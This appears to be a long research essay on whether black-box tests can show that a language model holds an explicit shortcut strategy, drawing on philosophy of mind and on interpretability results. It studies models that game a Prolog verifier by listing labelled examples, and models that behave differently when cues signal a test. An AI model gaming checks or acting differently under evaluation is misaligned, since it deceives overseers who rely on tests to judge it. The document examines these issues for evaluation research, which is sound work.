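Here xₛ is the input with opinion s, M(xₛ) is the probability the model gives to "correct", and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.9 when the user approves of the solution, 0.3 when the user disapproves and 0.6 when the user is unsure. With equal weights, the average is 0.6 whichever opinion the user wrote. The combined system therefore passes a test that changes the opinion, even though the model's individual predictions still depend on the opinion.

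Matton and colleagues measured how often a system ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5. They arranged the test so that the opinions were usually misleading. Six models without extra training scored 0.113 on average, far worse than guessing, and averaging with equal weights raised this to 0.609. The averaged system was unaffected by the opinions but only somewhat better than guessing at judging the mathematics.

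In a second task, the models judged from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal. The researchers trained them on data in which gender strongly predicted the job, then reversed that link in the test data. The score was 0.271 without averaging and 0.913 with it, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data. Averaging helps anyone who uses the system, but it left the models themselves as dependent on gender as before.

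The method works only for a shortcut the developer already knows, and it needs an accurate way to edit the input. The averaging would not remove a different shortcut. A black-box tester can't tell whether a provider averages predictions behind its interface.

Developers can also train on the variants. Matton and colleagues describe counterfactual data augmentation, in which developers add copies of the training examples with the shortcut feature changed. Renamed copies of the train problems would teach a model that names don't matter, but the model could then answer with lists of descriptions instead. Such lists would also have earned the reward in the run where Helff and colleagues rewarded only answers that remained correct after renaming. A developer who trains on one kind of change should therefore evaluate the result with a different kind.

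Training can also improve consistency much more than accuracy. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* describes a system that converts each logic problem into a diagram and feeds an encoding of it to the language model. Logically equivalent problems produce the same diagram, so part of the model's input stays fixed when the wording changes. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model without the diagrams changed its answer on 37.1% of reworded problems, while one with them did so on 16.6%. Accuracy on those problems was only slightly higher with the diagrams, at 66.8% compared with 62.7%. Training used a single logical form, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of training on variants.

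A model can even become more robust by relying less on its own working. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy wrote out the current equation after every operation. Another listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". The first solved 97.3% of the problems and the second 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% solved by a copy that answered with no working.

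The researchers then sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but a model that follows its own steps has to undo it. At the highest replacement rate, the copy that wrote out the equations got 190 answers right, and the one that listed only operations got 428.

The more robust copy's answers also depended less on its working. With interference, up to 35% of its correct answers came after incorrect working, compared with at most 3% for the other copy. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that it recognised patterns across the whole text instead of deriving each step from the last. Large reasoning models may behave differently from this 1.5-billion-weight model, and the tester must be able to insert text into the model's working. But the result shows that robustness to an answer-preserving change can be a sign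 of less step-by-step reasoning.

### Models that respond to signs of a test

Passing the test is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, assumes that the tester observes the model in only a finite set of situations, that some candidate policies respond to signals correlated with testing, such as a standard phrase in the prompt, and that at least two candidates behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The paper proves that no test limited to those situations can then tell the two candidates apart, however often the tester repeats it.

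The theorem follows almost entirely from the last assumption, because two policies that match in every test are indistinguishable by definition. Santos-Grueiro therefore says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. Its practical importance depends on whether such pairs really occur, and the paper constructs two examples.

In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava tiles. Guardrails are always visible in the tests but only half the time in use. A robust policy always avoids the lava, while a conditional one takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the policies failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In use, the robust policy failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional one 48.4%. Using the rule of three, the tester would have had great confidence in both policies, but only for grids with guardrails.

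The conditional policy needs no intention to deceive, only a cue that differs between tests and use. Santos-Grueiro also shows that the strength of the cue limits how much behaviour can differ:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any set of actions. I is how much information the model's input carries about whether the model is being tested, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If I is 0, the model's overall behaviour can't differ between testing and use, and if I is 0.02, V is at most 20 percentage points. A tester can lower I by taking problems from ordinary use, choosing plausible replacement names, and sending the original and edited versions in separate conversations.

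The other example is a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which Santos-Grueiro trained to give one label when the prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced ordinary use. When the announcements were worded as in training, the model chose the intended label every time, even on new questions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them, the model chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of the cases. Varying the cue would therefore expose this model's reliance on the training wording, though no change of input could distinguish two systems that give identical outputs on every input.

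## What would it mean for a model to represent a shortcut explicitly?

Two systems can give identical outputs but work differently inside. Helff and colleagues' test can't detect such a difference. They contrast shortcuts "explicitly represented in the model's reasoning process" with those that emerge "implicitly from output distributions", but they define neither phrase. The second is odd, because the distribution of a model's outputs is what needs explaining. "Explicit" could mean at least three things.

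### Three senses of "explicit"

A model's strategy is explicit in the written sense if its reasoning trace states it. For example, a model that lists the trains whenever it fails to find a rule might write, "I can't find a rule, so I'll just list the eastbound trains."

In the causal sense, the strategy is explicit if an internal state encodes it and causes the lists. For instance, a pattern of activations might appear whenever the model fails to find a rule, and cause the model to write a list. Suppressing that pattern would then stop the lists. None of this has to appear in the trace.

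In the descriptive sense, the strategy is only a true summary of what the model does. "It lists the trains when it can't find a rule" could be true of a model with hundreds of unrelated habits, such as one for problems with ten trains and another for problems that mention roofs, as long as the habits together produce lists when the model can't find a rule.

A strategy can be explicit in one sense and not in another. A model may mention listing the trains in its trace and then drop the idea. An internal state may also cause it to make lists that don't appear in the trace.

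Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models produce lists because they have "a weaker internal representation of the task objective", while larger ones fall back on lists deliberately. On the first explanation, the model has no firm encoding of what the task requires, whereas on the second it has one but something else overrides it. The resulting lists could be identical in both cases.

### The chess program and its queen

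The best-known example of the descriptive sense comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977). The designer of a chess program had complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program was even roughly equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

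Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks how a chess program might have acquired the habit of bringing its queen out early. He first sets aside a case he finds boring, in which the program contains a general rule to bring out the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances arise early in a game, the system constructs the goal of bringing out the queen while it runs. The goal is then explicit, although nobody would find it by reading the program. Similarly, a language model's activations might come to encode a listing strategy as the model works on a problem, even if its weights contain nothing recognisable as one.

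In the cases that interest Cummins, the system never constructs such a goal. Suppose the program considers its pieces from lowest rated to highest and moves the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare at the start of a game, so the other pieces fail the test and the search reaches the queen too soon. Or the program might use poor tactics to control the centre of the board, and good opponents might respond so that only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that early use of the queen is then really the opponent's goal.

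Both cases have counterparts in the train task. For example, a model might try several kinds of answer in a fixed order, with lists last. It would then list the trains when everything else had failed, even though no state in the model encodes the rule "list the trains when stuck".

The prompt could also be partly responsible, as the opponent is in chess. In the two-train example, the labels appear in the prompt as Prolog statements, and the shortcut repeats them exactly. A model with a general habit of copying statements in the required format would give this answer even if it had no strategy for getting past a verifier. A tester could check this by writing the labels as English sentences, which would not run as Prolog if the model copied them. Plain copying can't fully explain GPT-5 mini's list from train 0 to train 9, because that list left out the westbound trains.

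Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A chess program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". A system that runs this program will bring out its queen, but in his view it no more believes it should than a rubber band believes it should stretch. He would call the content a belief only if the system could use it as a premise and evaluate it against evidence. By this standard, a model could have a built-in listing instruction without believing anything about lists or verifiers.

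### Fitting a rule and following it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers but guide none of them.

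Fitting corresponds to the descriptive sense, because a rule fits behavior when it describes that behavior truly. For Quine, a rule guides behavior when it causes it, and the speaker must also know the rule and be able to state it. His definition of guiding therefore combines the causal sense with something like the written one. This causes few problems with schoolboys, but the two senses need to be kept separate for a language model, because a model may output a rule that has no influence on its answer.

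The causal sense alone is closer to a view Quine attributes to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar rather than another that allows the same sentences. Quine doesn't reject this outright, but he asks what evidence could support it. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed can't show which grammar they follow, since the two grammars agree on every sentence. The evidence would have to come from other dispositions, such as a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences.

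He also warns against simply asking the speakers. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking a native speaker which division is real achieves nothing unless the linguist has an independent test of what the question means. A tester who asks a model whether it "really" has a listing strategy faces the same problem.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh offered a different criterion in 1990, based on how much work a system must do to use a piece of information. The numeral "5" gives the number at once, while "the fifth root of 3125" gives it only after a calculation, so the numeral is more explicit. For Kirsh, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on who or what is using the information. He contrasted this process view with a structural view, on which explicitness depends on the form of the encoding. *Explicitness with psychological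 ground* defends a position between the two that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

By Kirsh's criterion, the statement "eastbound(train0)" in the train task makes that train's label more explicit than the genuine rule does, because Prolog has to look up the train's car and its colour before it can apply the rule. But the rule makes the pattern explicit, while someone with only a list of such statements would have to work it out.

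The criterion doesn't settle whether a model has an explicit strategy in the causal sense, because information can be easy to extract from a state that has no effect on behaviour. For example, a researcher might predict from a model's activations that the model is about to write a list, even though those activations play no part in producing it.

### Two speakers who agree on 100 sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans describes a case in which two different causal structures could produce the same behaviour. Wright (1986) sets out the details in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. A small language has 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names, such as "John", to one of ten predicates, such as "is bald". One speaker understands them through 100 separate dispositions, one per sentence. Another has 20 internal states,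 one for each name and predicate. Two of these states help explain her understanding of any sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences. Once both speakers have learned the language, they understand all 100 sentences in the same way.

Evans points out that we could tell the two speakers apart by how they learn. Suppose each has learned the 19 sentences that are about John or contain "is bald". Those sentences include every word in the language. The speaker with a state for each word can then understand the remaining 81 sentences immediately, while the other has to learn them one at a time.

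Patterns of loss also provide evidence. If an injury destroys the state for "is bald", the speaker loses exactly the ten sentences that contain those words. If the speaker instead had 100 separate dispositions and an injury destroyed ten at random, it would remove all ten sentences for a single word only about once in 870 billion cases.

But a shared pattern of loss can have another cause. The philosopher Martin Davies made this point in a 1987 paper, which *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) summarises. He imagines a speaker who stores 100 separate entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which need two kinds of nutrient to survive. When a supply fails, the speaker loses a whole group of related sentences, just as they would if they lost a single state for a word. This happens because the cells share a supply of nutrients, not because they share information about what the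 word means.

Davies therefore adds a test of revision. When a speaker with one state for the name "John" learns that it refers to someone else, she needs to change only that state to update her understanding of all ten sentences about John, whereas the speaker with the grid has to change ten entries.

Revision can also separate theories that differ much less. A full theory of the language needs ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates and one for how a name and a predicate combine, which makes 21. Another theory manages with 20 by building the rule of combination into each predicate's axiom. Davies's subtitle asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter, presumably because of these two totals. Suppose the language changes so that joining a name to a predicate describes the past, and "John is bald" comes to mean that he used to be bald. The theories predict different amounts of relearning:

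| What the speaker has | Axioms | Sentences understood after learning 19 | Changes if a name gets a new bearer | Changes if all sentences come to describe the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for each sentence | 100 | 19 | 10 | 100 |
| Names, predicates and a rule of combination | 21 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Names, and predicates with the rule built in | 20 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

The nutrient example shows how a tester could misread evidence about shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced no lists at low effort, so lowering its effort removed lists from every kind of train problem at once. This doesn't show that a single listing strategy was switched off, because effort affects nearly everything the model does. A change aimed at the lists would give better evidence. For example, a developer could train the model on a few kinds of train problem where lists no longer earn credit, and see whether lists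 also disappear from the other kinds while the rest of its behaviour stays much the same.

Wright objects that evidence about learning and loss reveals only the causal structure behind a speaker's abilities. Someone could keep the theory with 100 axioms and add that one physical state helps to cause the speaker's responses to all ten sentences about John, so Wright asks why we should describe that state as information about what "John" means. He also notes that Evans describes 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms, which leaves no state for the rule of combination. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* adds that a more elaborate version of the nutrient example might be a counterexample to the test of revision too, and concludes that these states are not a form of knowledge at all.

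Researchers who study shortcuts can accept that last conclusion, because their work doesn't depend on whether the state counts as knowledge. But Wright's main objection still applies. Even if one state contributes to every list a model writes, that state might encode "list the examples" or only "the search for a rule has failed". Researchers would have to find out what else the state does to tell which it encodes.

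### Is there anything to find beyond the dispositions?

Another objection is that the search for an internal state is misguided. On a dispositional account, having a belief or a strategy means being disposed to behave in certain ways. The classic source is Ryle's *Concept of Mind*, which treats much of our talk about minds as talk about capacities and tendencies.

The dispositional account can require very rich dispositions, which makes it stronger than it may first appear. Wright, following Evans, compares a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat only avoids the food, whereas the person may avoid it, keep it away from their family, take small doses to build up resistance, or take a larger dose to get out of an obligation. Evans used the contrast to argue that a speaker's grasp of the axioms is not a belief, since it serves only to interpret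 and produce sentences. But a dispositionalist can accept the contrast, because the person's readiness to act in these different ways is itself a set of dispositions.

In the train task, the dispositionalist account would require much more than a tendency to list trains. Suppose a model would also exploit the same loophole on other tasks, stop writing lists if it learned that the checker renames the trains, explain the loophole when asked, and write a stricter checker on request. A dispositionalist would say that this model has the strategy of exploiting the checker, and that examining its internals could show only how it carries the strategy out. We treat people the same way. If a chess player always brought her queen out early and defended the practice in conversation, we would say that she believed in it without needing a brain scan.

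Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, rejects accounts of this kind for intelligence. He argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one might be intelligent because of how it processes information. His example is a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. The number of such conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle write down every sensible one. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but only because the programmers had already done the thinking.

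The same design would work for the train task. A table could store the answer that GPT-5 nano would give to every possible problem. It would list the trains wherever GPT-5 nano does, but deleting one entry would not affect the others. The table would therefore contain no state that encodes a listing strategy, even if GPT-5 nano has one.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. Even if every train had three cars, which allows 8,000 different trains, a table for problems with 32 trains would need about 10¹²⁵ entries (8,000³²), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system with such wide-ranging abilities must therefore be organised more economically, which is a good reason to treat its behaviour as evidence about its internal organisation. But anyone who argues this way concedes that the organisation matters. The argument is also less convincing for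 shortcuts than for conversation, because a few dozen separate habits could easily fit in a network and might be enough to produce all the lists that a tester sees.

*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* instead argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. For example, a table completed last year could not discuss this morning's news. If so, Block has not described two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence. Block's defenders could give the machine more inputs and a larger table, but they would then have to show that no similar gaps remained in its behaviour.

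A dispositionalist can also accept the example and say that the table has a listing strategy, much as Dennett's chess program has a view about its queen. Block's argument is about intelligence, so it doesn't rule this out. The two sides then agree about the facts, including that the table and the network work differently, and disagree mainly about when to say a system "has" a strategy.

### The causal sense and what turns on it

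From here on, an explicit strategy is a shortcut encoded in an internal state that causes the behaviour. Following Evans and Davies, the same state must contribute to the shortcut across many problems, and changing what the state encodes must change the shortcut to match. The state can be spread over many parts of the network. It doesn't have to appear in the reasoning trace or meet Cummins's standard for belief, so a built-in instruction to list the trains would count.

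A pattern is implicit if it recurs in the outputs but no single state encodes it as a strategy. For example, a chess program's queen moves may result from the order in which it considers its pieces. Some models will fall between explicit and implicit, such as one in which five separate states each produce lists on a different kind of problem.

This sense has a practical advantage over the dispositional account, though it doesn't refute that account. A tester sees only a small sample of a model's dispositions and has to predict the rest. Helff and colleagues mention another rule-finding task, in which plants with purple leaves are toxic and plants with green leaves are safe. If a model lists trains because of a state that encodes "when no rule turns up, list the labelled examples", it will probably list toxic plants too, even if it has never seen such a problem. If it lists trains because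 of habits tied to the wording of train problems, it may not list plants at all. Neither prediction is certain, since the general state might need a trigger specific to trains, and narrow habits sometimes spread.

The cause also affects which repair would work. Two models could respond identically to every prompt and still change in different ways when a developer retrains them, just as Evans's speakers understand the same 100 sentences but would lose or revise that understanding differently. If a single state produces the lists, a developer might remove the shortcut from many tasks by altering that state. If many separate habits produce them, the developer would need to retrain the model on a wide range of tasks with a verifier that rejects lists. If the model is just copying Prolog statements from the prompt, rewriting the prompt might be enough.

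## Can outputs tell an explicit strategy from an implicit pattern?

Outputs can distinguish an explicit strategy from an implicit pattern only if the two would lead to different outputs. Helff and colleagues' renaming test can't distinguish them, because either a single internal state or a collection of habits can produce answers that depend on the trains' names. A different output test might work better, but the tester would first need a reason to expect the two to produce different outputs.

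### Two hypotheses that predict the same lists

Suppose a tester has two hypotheses about a model. Under the strategy hypothesis, an internal state encodes "if no rule turns up, list the eastbound trains", and that state causes the model's lists. Under the habits hypothesis, the model has a few dozen habits, each for a different kind of train problem, and no single state encodes the strategy. Suppose also that both hypotheses predict the same probability distribution over answers to every possible prompt.

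The tester can compare the hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed answers on one hypothesis divided by their probability on the other. If the model gives answers y₁ to yₙ to prompts x₁ to xₙ in separate conversations, the ratio is

LR = [S(y₁ | x₁) / H(y₁ | x₁)] × … × [S(yₙ | xₙ) / H(yₙ | xₙ)]

where S gives the probabilities on the strategy hypothesis and H those on the habits hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies the odds they held before the test by this ratio to get the odds they should hold afterwards. Here every fraction equals 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't move.

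For example, if both hypotheses predict a list on 70% of problems, the chance of exactly seven lists in ten problems is about 27% under either. Testing ten thousand problems would measure the 70% very precisely but wouldn't change the odds between the hypotheses. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict the same earlier answers. Isomorphic verification doesn't help either, since the verifier uses only the answer.

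The tester may still have good reasons to prefer one hypothesis, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Those reasons affect the odds before the test, but the outputs give no further reason to prefer either hypothesis.

Outputs can still separate the hypotheses if they agree only on the inputs tried so far. Helff and colleagues' example of toxic plants with purple leaves could serve as a new test. Suppose that, on plant problems the model can't solve, the strategy hypothesis predicts a list of toxic plants 70% of the time and the habits hypothesis 5% of the time. Every result on trains has a likelihood ratio of 1, but a single list of toxic plants would multiply the odds in favor of the strategy hypothesis by 14. The tester in this case needs only the right prompt and black-box access to try it.

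Nobody has shown that GPT-5 nano or any other real model is a strict case, and two separately trained language models would hardly ever match on every input. But a difference between two particular networks doesn't show whether the model has a listing strategy or only habits, because many different networks could have either. If even one possible network with only habits would produce the same outputs as the model, the tester can't conclude from those outputs that the model has a strategy.

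### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They define a system's mechanism, written θ, as the rule by which its current state produces its next state. A claim about the mechanism might be that it has more than some amount of a property. The experimenter has a fixed set of actions, such as sending a particular prompt or altering a particular internal unit, and each action produces results with probabilities that depend on θ.

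A certificate is a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert the claim. At error level α, it must assert a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism and however long the experiment runs. What a certificate can achieve depends on one number:

D* = max_w inf_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of results from action a, and wₐ is the share of trials that use that action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one trial raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of θ over θ′ when θ is true. The term inf means the lowest value over all mechanisms θ′ that would make the claim false, or the limit if no mechanism reaches it. This value corresponds to the false mechanism that is hardest to tell from the true one. D* is the average information per trial for this hardest comparison when the mix of actions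 is chosen to make it as easy as possible.

If D* is 0, no certificate can assert the claim with probability above α, however many trials it uses. In the simplest case, a false rival produces exactly the same data as the true mechanism, so the certificate must assert the claim with the same probability for both. That probability can be at most α, because the claim is false for the rival. With α = 5%, a certificate would assert a true claim at most 5% of the time.

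If D* is above 0, a certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 5%, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3. A D* of 0.03 then requires at least 100 trials, and a D* of 0.0003 at least 10,000. He and colleagues also describe an adaptive procedure that approaches this minimum as α gets smaller, without knowing the mechanism in advance. The theorem assumes finitely many actions and results, and that every result is possible under every mechanism.

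For shortcuts, the claim would be that a model has an explicit listing strategy, and the tester could only prompt the model. Block's lookup table, extended to store probabilities, is a false rival that produces the same data, so D* is 0. A tester who rules out such tables because of their size still faces the rival with a few dozen habits. Any certificate based on outputs therefore depends on an assumption about which mechanisms are possible.

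### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

He and colleagues build two tiny systems, each with four on-off units, whose results match exactly in one kind of test. In the recurrent network, each unit takes the other three as input and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The four units do this correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads its state two steps later.

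The other system is a chain in which information flows only forwards. Its first unit takes either of its two values with equal probability unless the experimenter sets it, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two steps later. Unit 3 matches unit 1 if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens about 57.8% of the time (0.697² + 0.303²).

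The recurrent network gives the same figure. Unit 1's starting value reaches the output by three routes, and each other unit's starting value reaches it by two. Because a unit checks only for an odd number, pairs of routes cancel, and the output depends only on unit 1's starting value and the noise. The two systems therefore match from all 16 starting states.

The recurrent network and the chain differ in integrated information, which roughly measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would disappear if someone cut it in the least damaging way. The network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores 0. A disputed theory equates this quantity with consciousness, but He and colleagues use it only as an exactly calculable property of a mechanism. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output after two steps gets a D* of 0. If the experimenter also records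 one interior unit, the expected odds reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

The outputs match only after exactly two steps. They differ clearly after one step and slightly after three, so an experimenter who could choose the delay would find the difference from outputs alone. But He and colleagues prove that every network of this type has a feed-forward twin for any single delay chosen in advance. The twin of a network with n units needs n(T + 1) units to match it after T steps.

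### Equal scores and different circuits

Exact twins are artificial, but ordinary training also produces networks that perform equally well and work differently. In one study, He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were right every time. To find out which units carried the answer, they ran a network on two sequences and copied the activations of some units from one run into the other. They counted those units as sufficient if the output changed to match the copied activations more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

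The researchers found the same with Pythia-160m, a small language model whose developers trained it ten times with different random seeds. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and it must supply the recipient's name. The ten versions were 91% to 99% accurate. The answer depended on one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) in two versions, two heads in four versions, three heads in three versions, and apparently five heads in the remaining version.

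The mechanism can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. In one of these training runs, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

This evidence is more realistic than the twins but weaker, because versions with equal accuracy can still give different outputs. Versions that score 91% and 99% give different answers to some prompts, and even two that score 99% may fail on different ones. A tester who collected those failures might be able to tell the versions apart, but might not be able to say how many heads each one used.

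### Clocks and pizzas

An older example shows that the result can depend on how much of the output the tester sees. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. People do the same with 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

The researchers concluded that their networks had learned two different methods. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock method adds the two angles, as a clock hand does. The Pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and checks which slice of the circle it lies in. Each network gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the highest:

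Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, in the simplest case. On an ordinary clock face, w is 30°. Both 3 + 3 and 1 + 5 make 6, and the Clock method gives the answer 6 a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza method gives it 1 for 3 + 3 but only 0.5 for 1 + 5, since the midpoint of 1 and 5 is closer to the centre of the circle. The extra factor shrinks the scores of all the answers equally, so 6 still wins.

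The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre. The trained networks avoided this problem by combining several circles with different spacings. One Pizza network was right only 32.8% of the time when the researchers restricted it to a single circle, but the complete network was always right, as was the Clock network. A tester who saw only the answers could try all 3,481 pairs of numbers without finding a difference between the two networks.

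A tester with strict black-box access could not tell the two networks apart, but one who also saw their answer scores, the equivalent of token probabilities, could. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the distance between the two inputs. The measure was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

Researchers now dispute whether the methods differ. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalysed two of the original trained networks and found nearly identical internal geometry. Either way, a claim that two models work differently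 has to specify the level of detail at which they differ. For example, two models might both use a listing strategy but carry it out with different attention heads.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example closest to the distinction between an explicit strategy and an implicit pattern. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Running a network on every pixel draws a picture that records all of the network's outputs on the grid.

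One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. It draws an almost symmetrical skull. The researchers then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the picture in the conventional way, and its skull looks identical to the first.

The networks build their pictures of a skull very differently. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, so both halves of the face come from the same information. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers of patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull. Changing a single weight in the bred network opened the mouth wider or closed one eye, and the picture was still a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture with no recognisable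 pattern.

Symmetry is explicit, in the causal sense, in the bred network but implicit in the trained one, whose output is symmetrical although no internal state encodes the symmetry. The two networks resemble Evans's two speakers, who understood the same 100 sentences in different ways, except that Kumar and colleagues actually built both systems and could look inside. Someone who had only the two pictures could not have told which network encoded the symmetry.

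The researchers suspect that large language models have the same kind of disorganised internals, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that GPT-3 had no single routine for counting. But a newer model that gets both sums right may still lack one, because separate routines can each give the right answer.

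### Establishing a mechanism by intervention

A researcher who can alter a model's internals has more actions to choose from, which can raise D* above 0. He and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They searched each model for small sets of attention heads that seemed to carry the answer to a task. Before running the decisive tests, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough" and predictions of how many trials each certificate would need.

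Each trial used a new pair of prompts and copied the activations of the chosen heads from one run to the other. Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, after between 32 and about 45,000 trials. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. Some certified differences would not show up in the models' scores. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled a country's capital at least 99.9% of the time, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads to carry the answer and the other two needed exactly three.

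Such claims are easy to get wrong without a certificate. In an earlier set of models, the researchers estimated success rates from 100 prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, they still accepted it 38% of the time. The required number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between a set's true success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap takes about four times as many trials.

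The method also worked for a behaviour closer to a listing strategy. Earlier research had suggested that models refuse harmful requests because of a single direction in their activations (one pattern across many units). In five models, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 trials to certify that removing one such direction stopped more than 90% of refusals. The models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Researchers could run a similar experiment on GPT-OSS 120B to look for a direction whose removal stops the lists.

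Showing that a model has no listing strategy would be much harder than showing that it has one. A researcher would have to rule out every state that could produce the lists on its own, and nobody has identified all of those states. Certifying how many heads a task needs involves the same difference in difficulty. A researcher can certify that some set of heads is enough with one good example, but certifying that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. For the largest of the three Qwen models, it took 100 trials to certify that three heads were enough to recall a capital, and about 331,000 to certify that no two were.

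### A test that works only with an assumption

A tester without internal access can make progress by assuming that an explicit strategy and an implicit pattern respond differently to some prompt, such as "do not name individual trains or cars". If a single state produces the lists, this instruction might switch it off, whereas dozens of separate habits might each need suppressing. Suppose the tester expects a model with a strategy to obey 60% of the time and one with only habits to obey 40% of the time.

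Each time the model obeys, the odds in favour of a strategy rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each time it disobeys, they fall by a factor of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the model does have a strategy, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.6 ln(1.5) + 0.4 ln(2/3) ≈ 0.081

per trial. Starting from even odds, the tester needs a total of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to reach 20 to 1, and 3.0/0.081 is about 37 trials. He and colleagues' minimum gives the same number for these two hypotheses at an error level of 5%.

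This is an average, and a single run of 37 trials can turn out quite differently. If the model has a strategy, the odds will exceed 20 to 1 in about 46% of such runs and favour the wrong hypothesis in about 11%. A better plan is to continue until the model has obeyed eight more times than it has disobeyed, which puts the odds at about 26 to 1. This takes 40 trials on average if the model has a strategy. If it has only habits, the tester has only a 4% chance of ever reaching that point.

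The number of trials depends heavily on how different the two predictions are:

| Expected obedience with a strategy | Expected obedience with only habits | Trials for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 70% | 30% | 9 |
| 60% | 40% | 37 |
| 55% | 45% | About 150 |
| 51% | 49% | About 3,700 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The trials should use different problems, and only ones where the model would otherwise write a list. The tester can't identify those from a single earlier run, since a model that listed the trains once might not do so again, even without the instruction. Running each problem several times without the instruction would show how often the model omits the list anyway.

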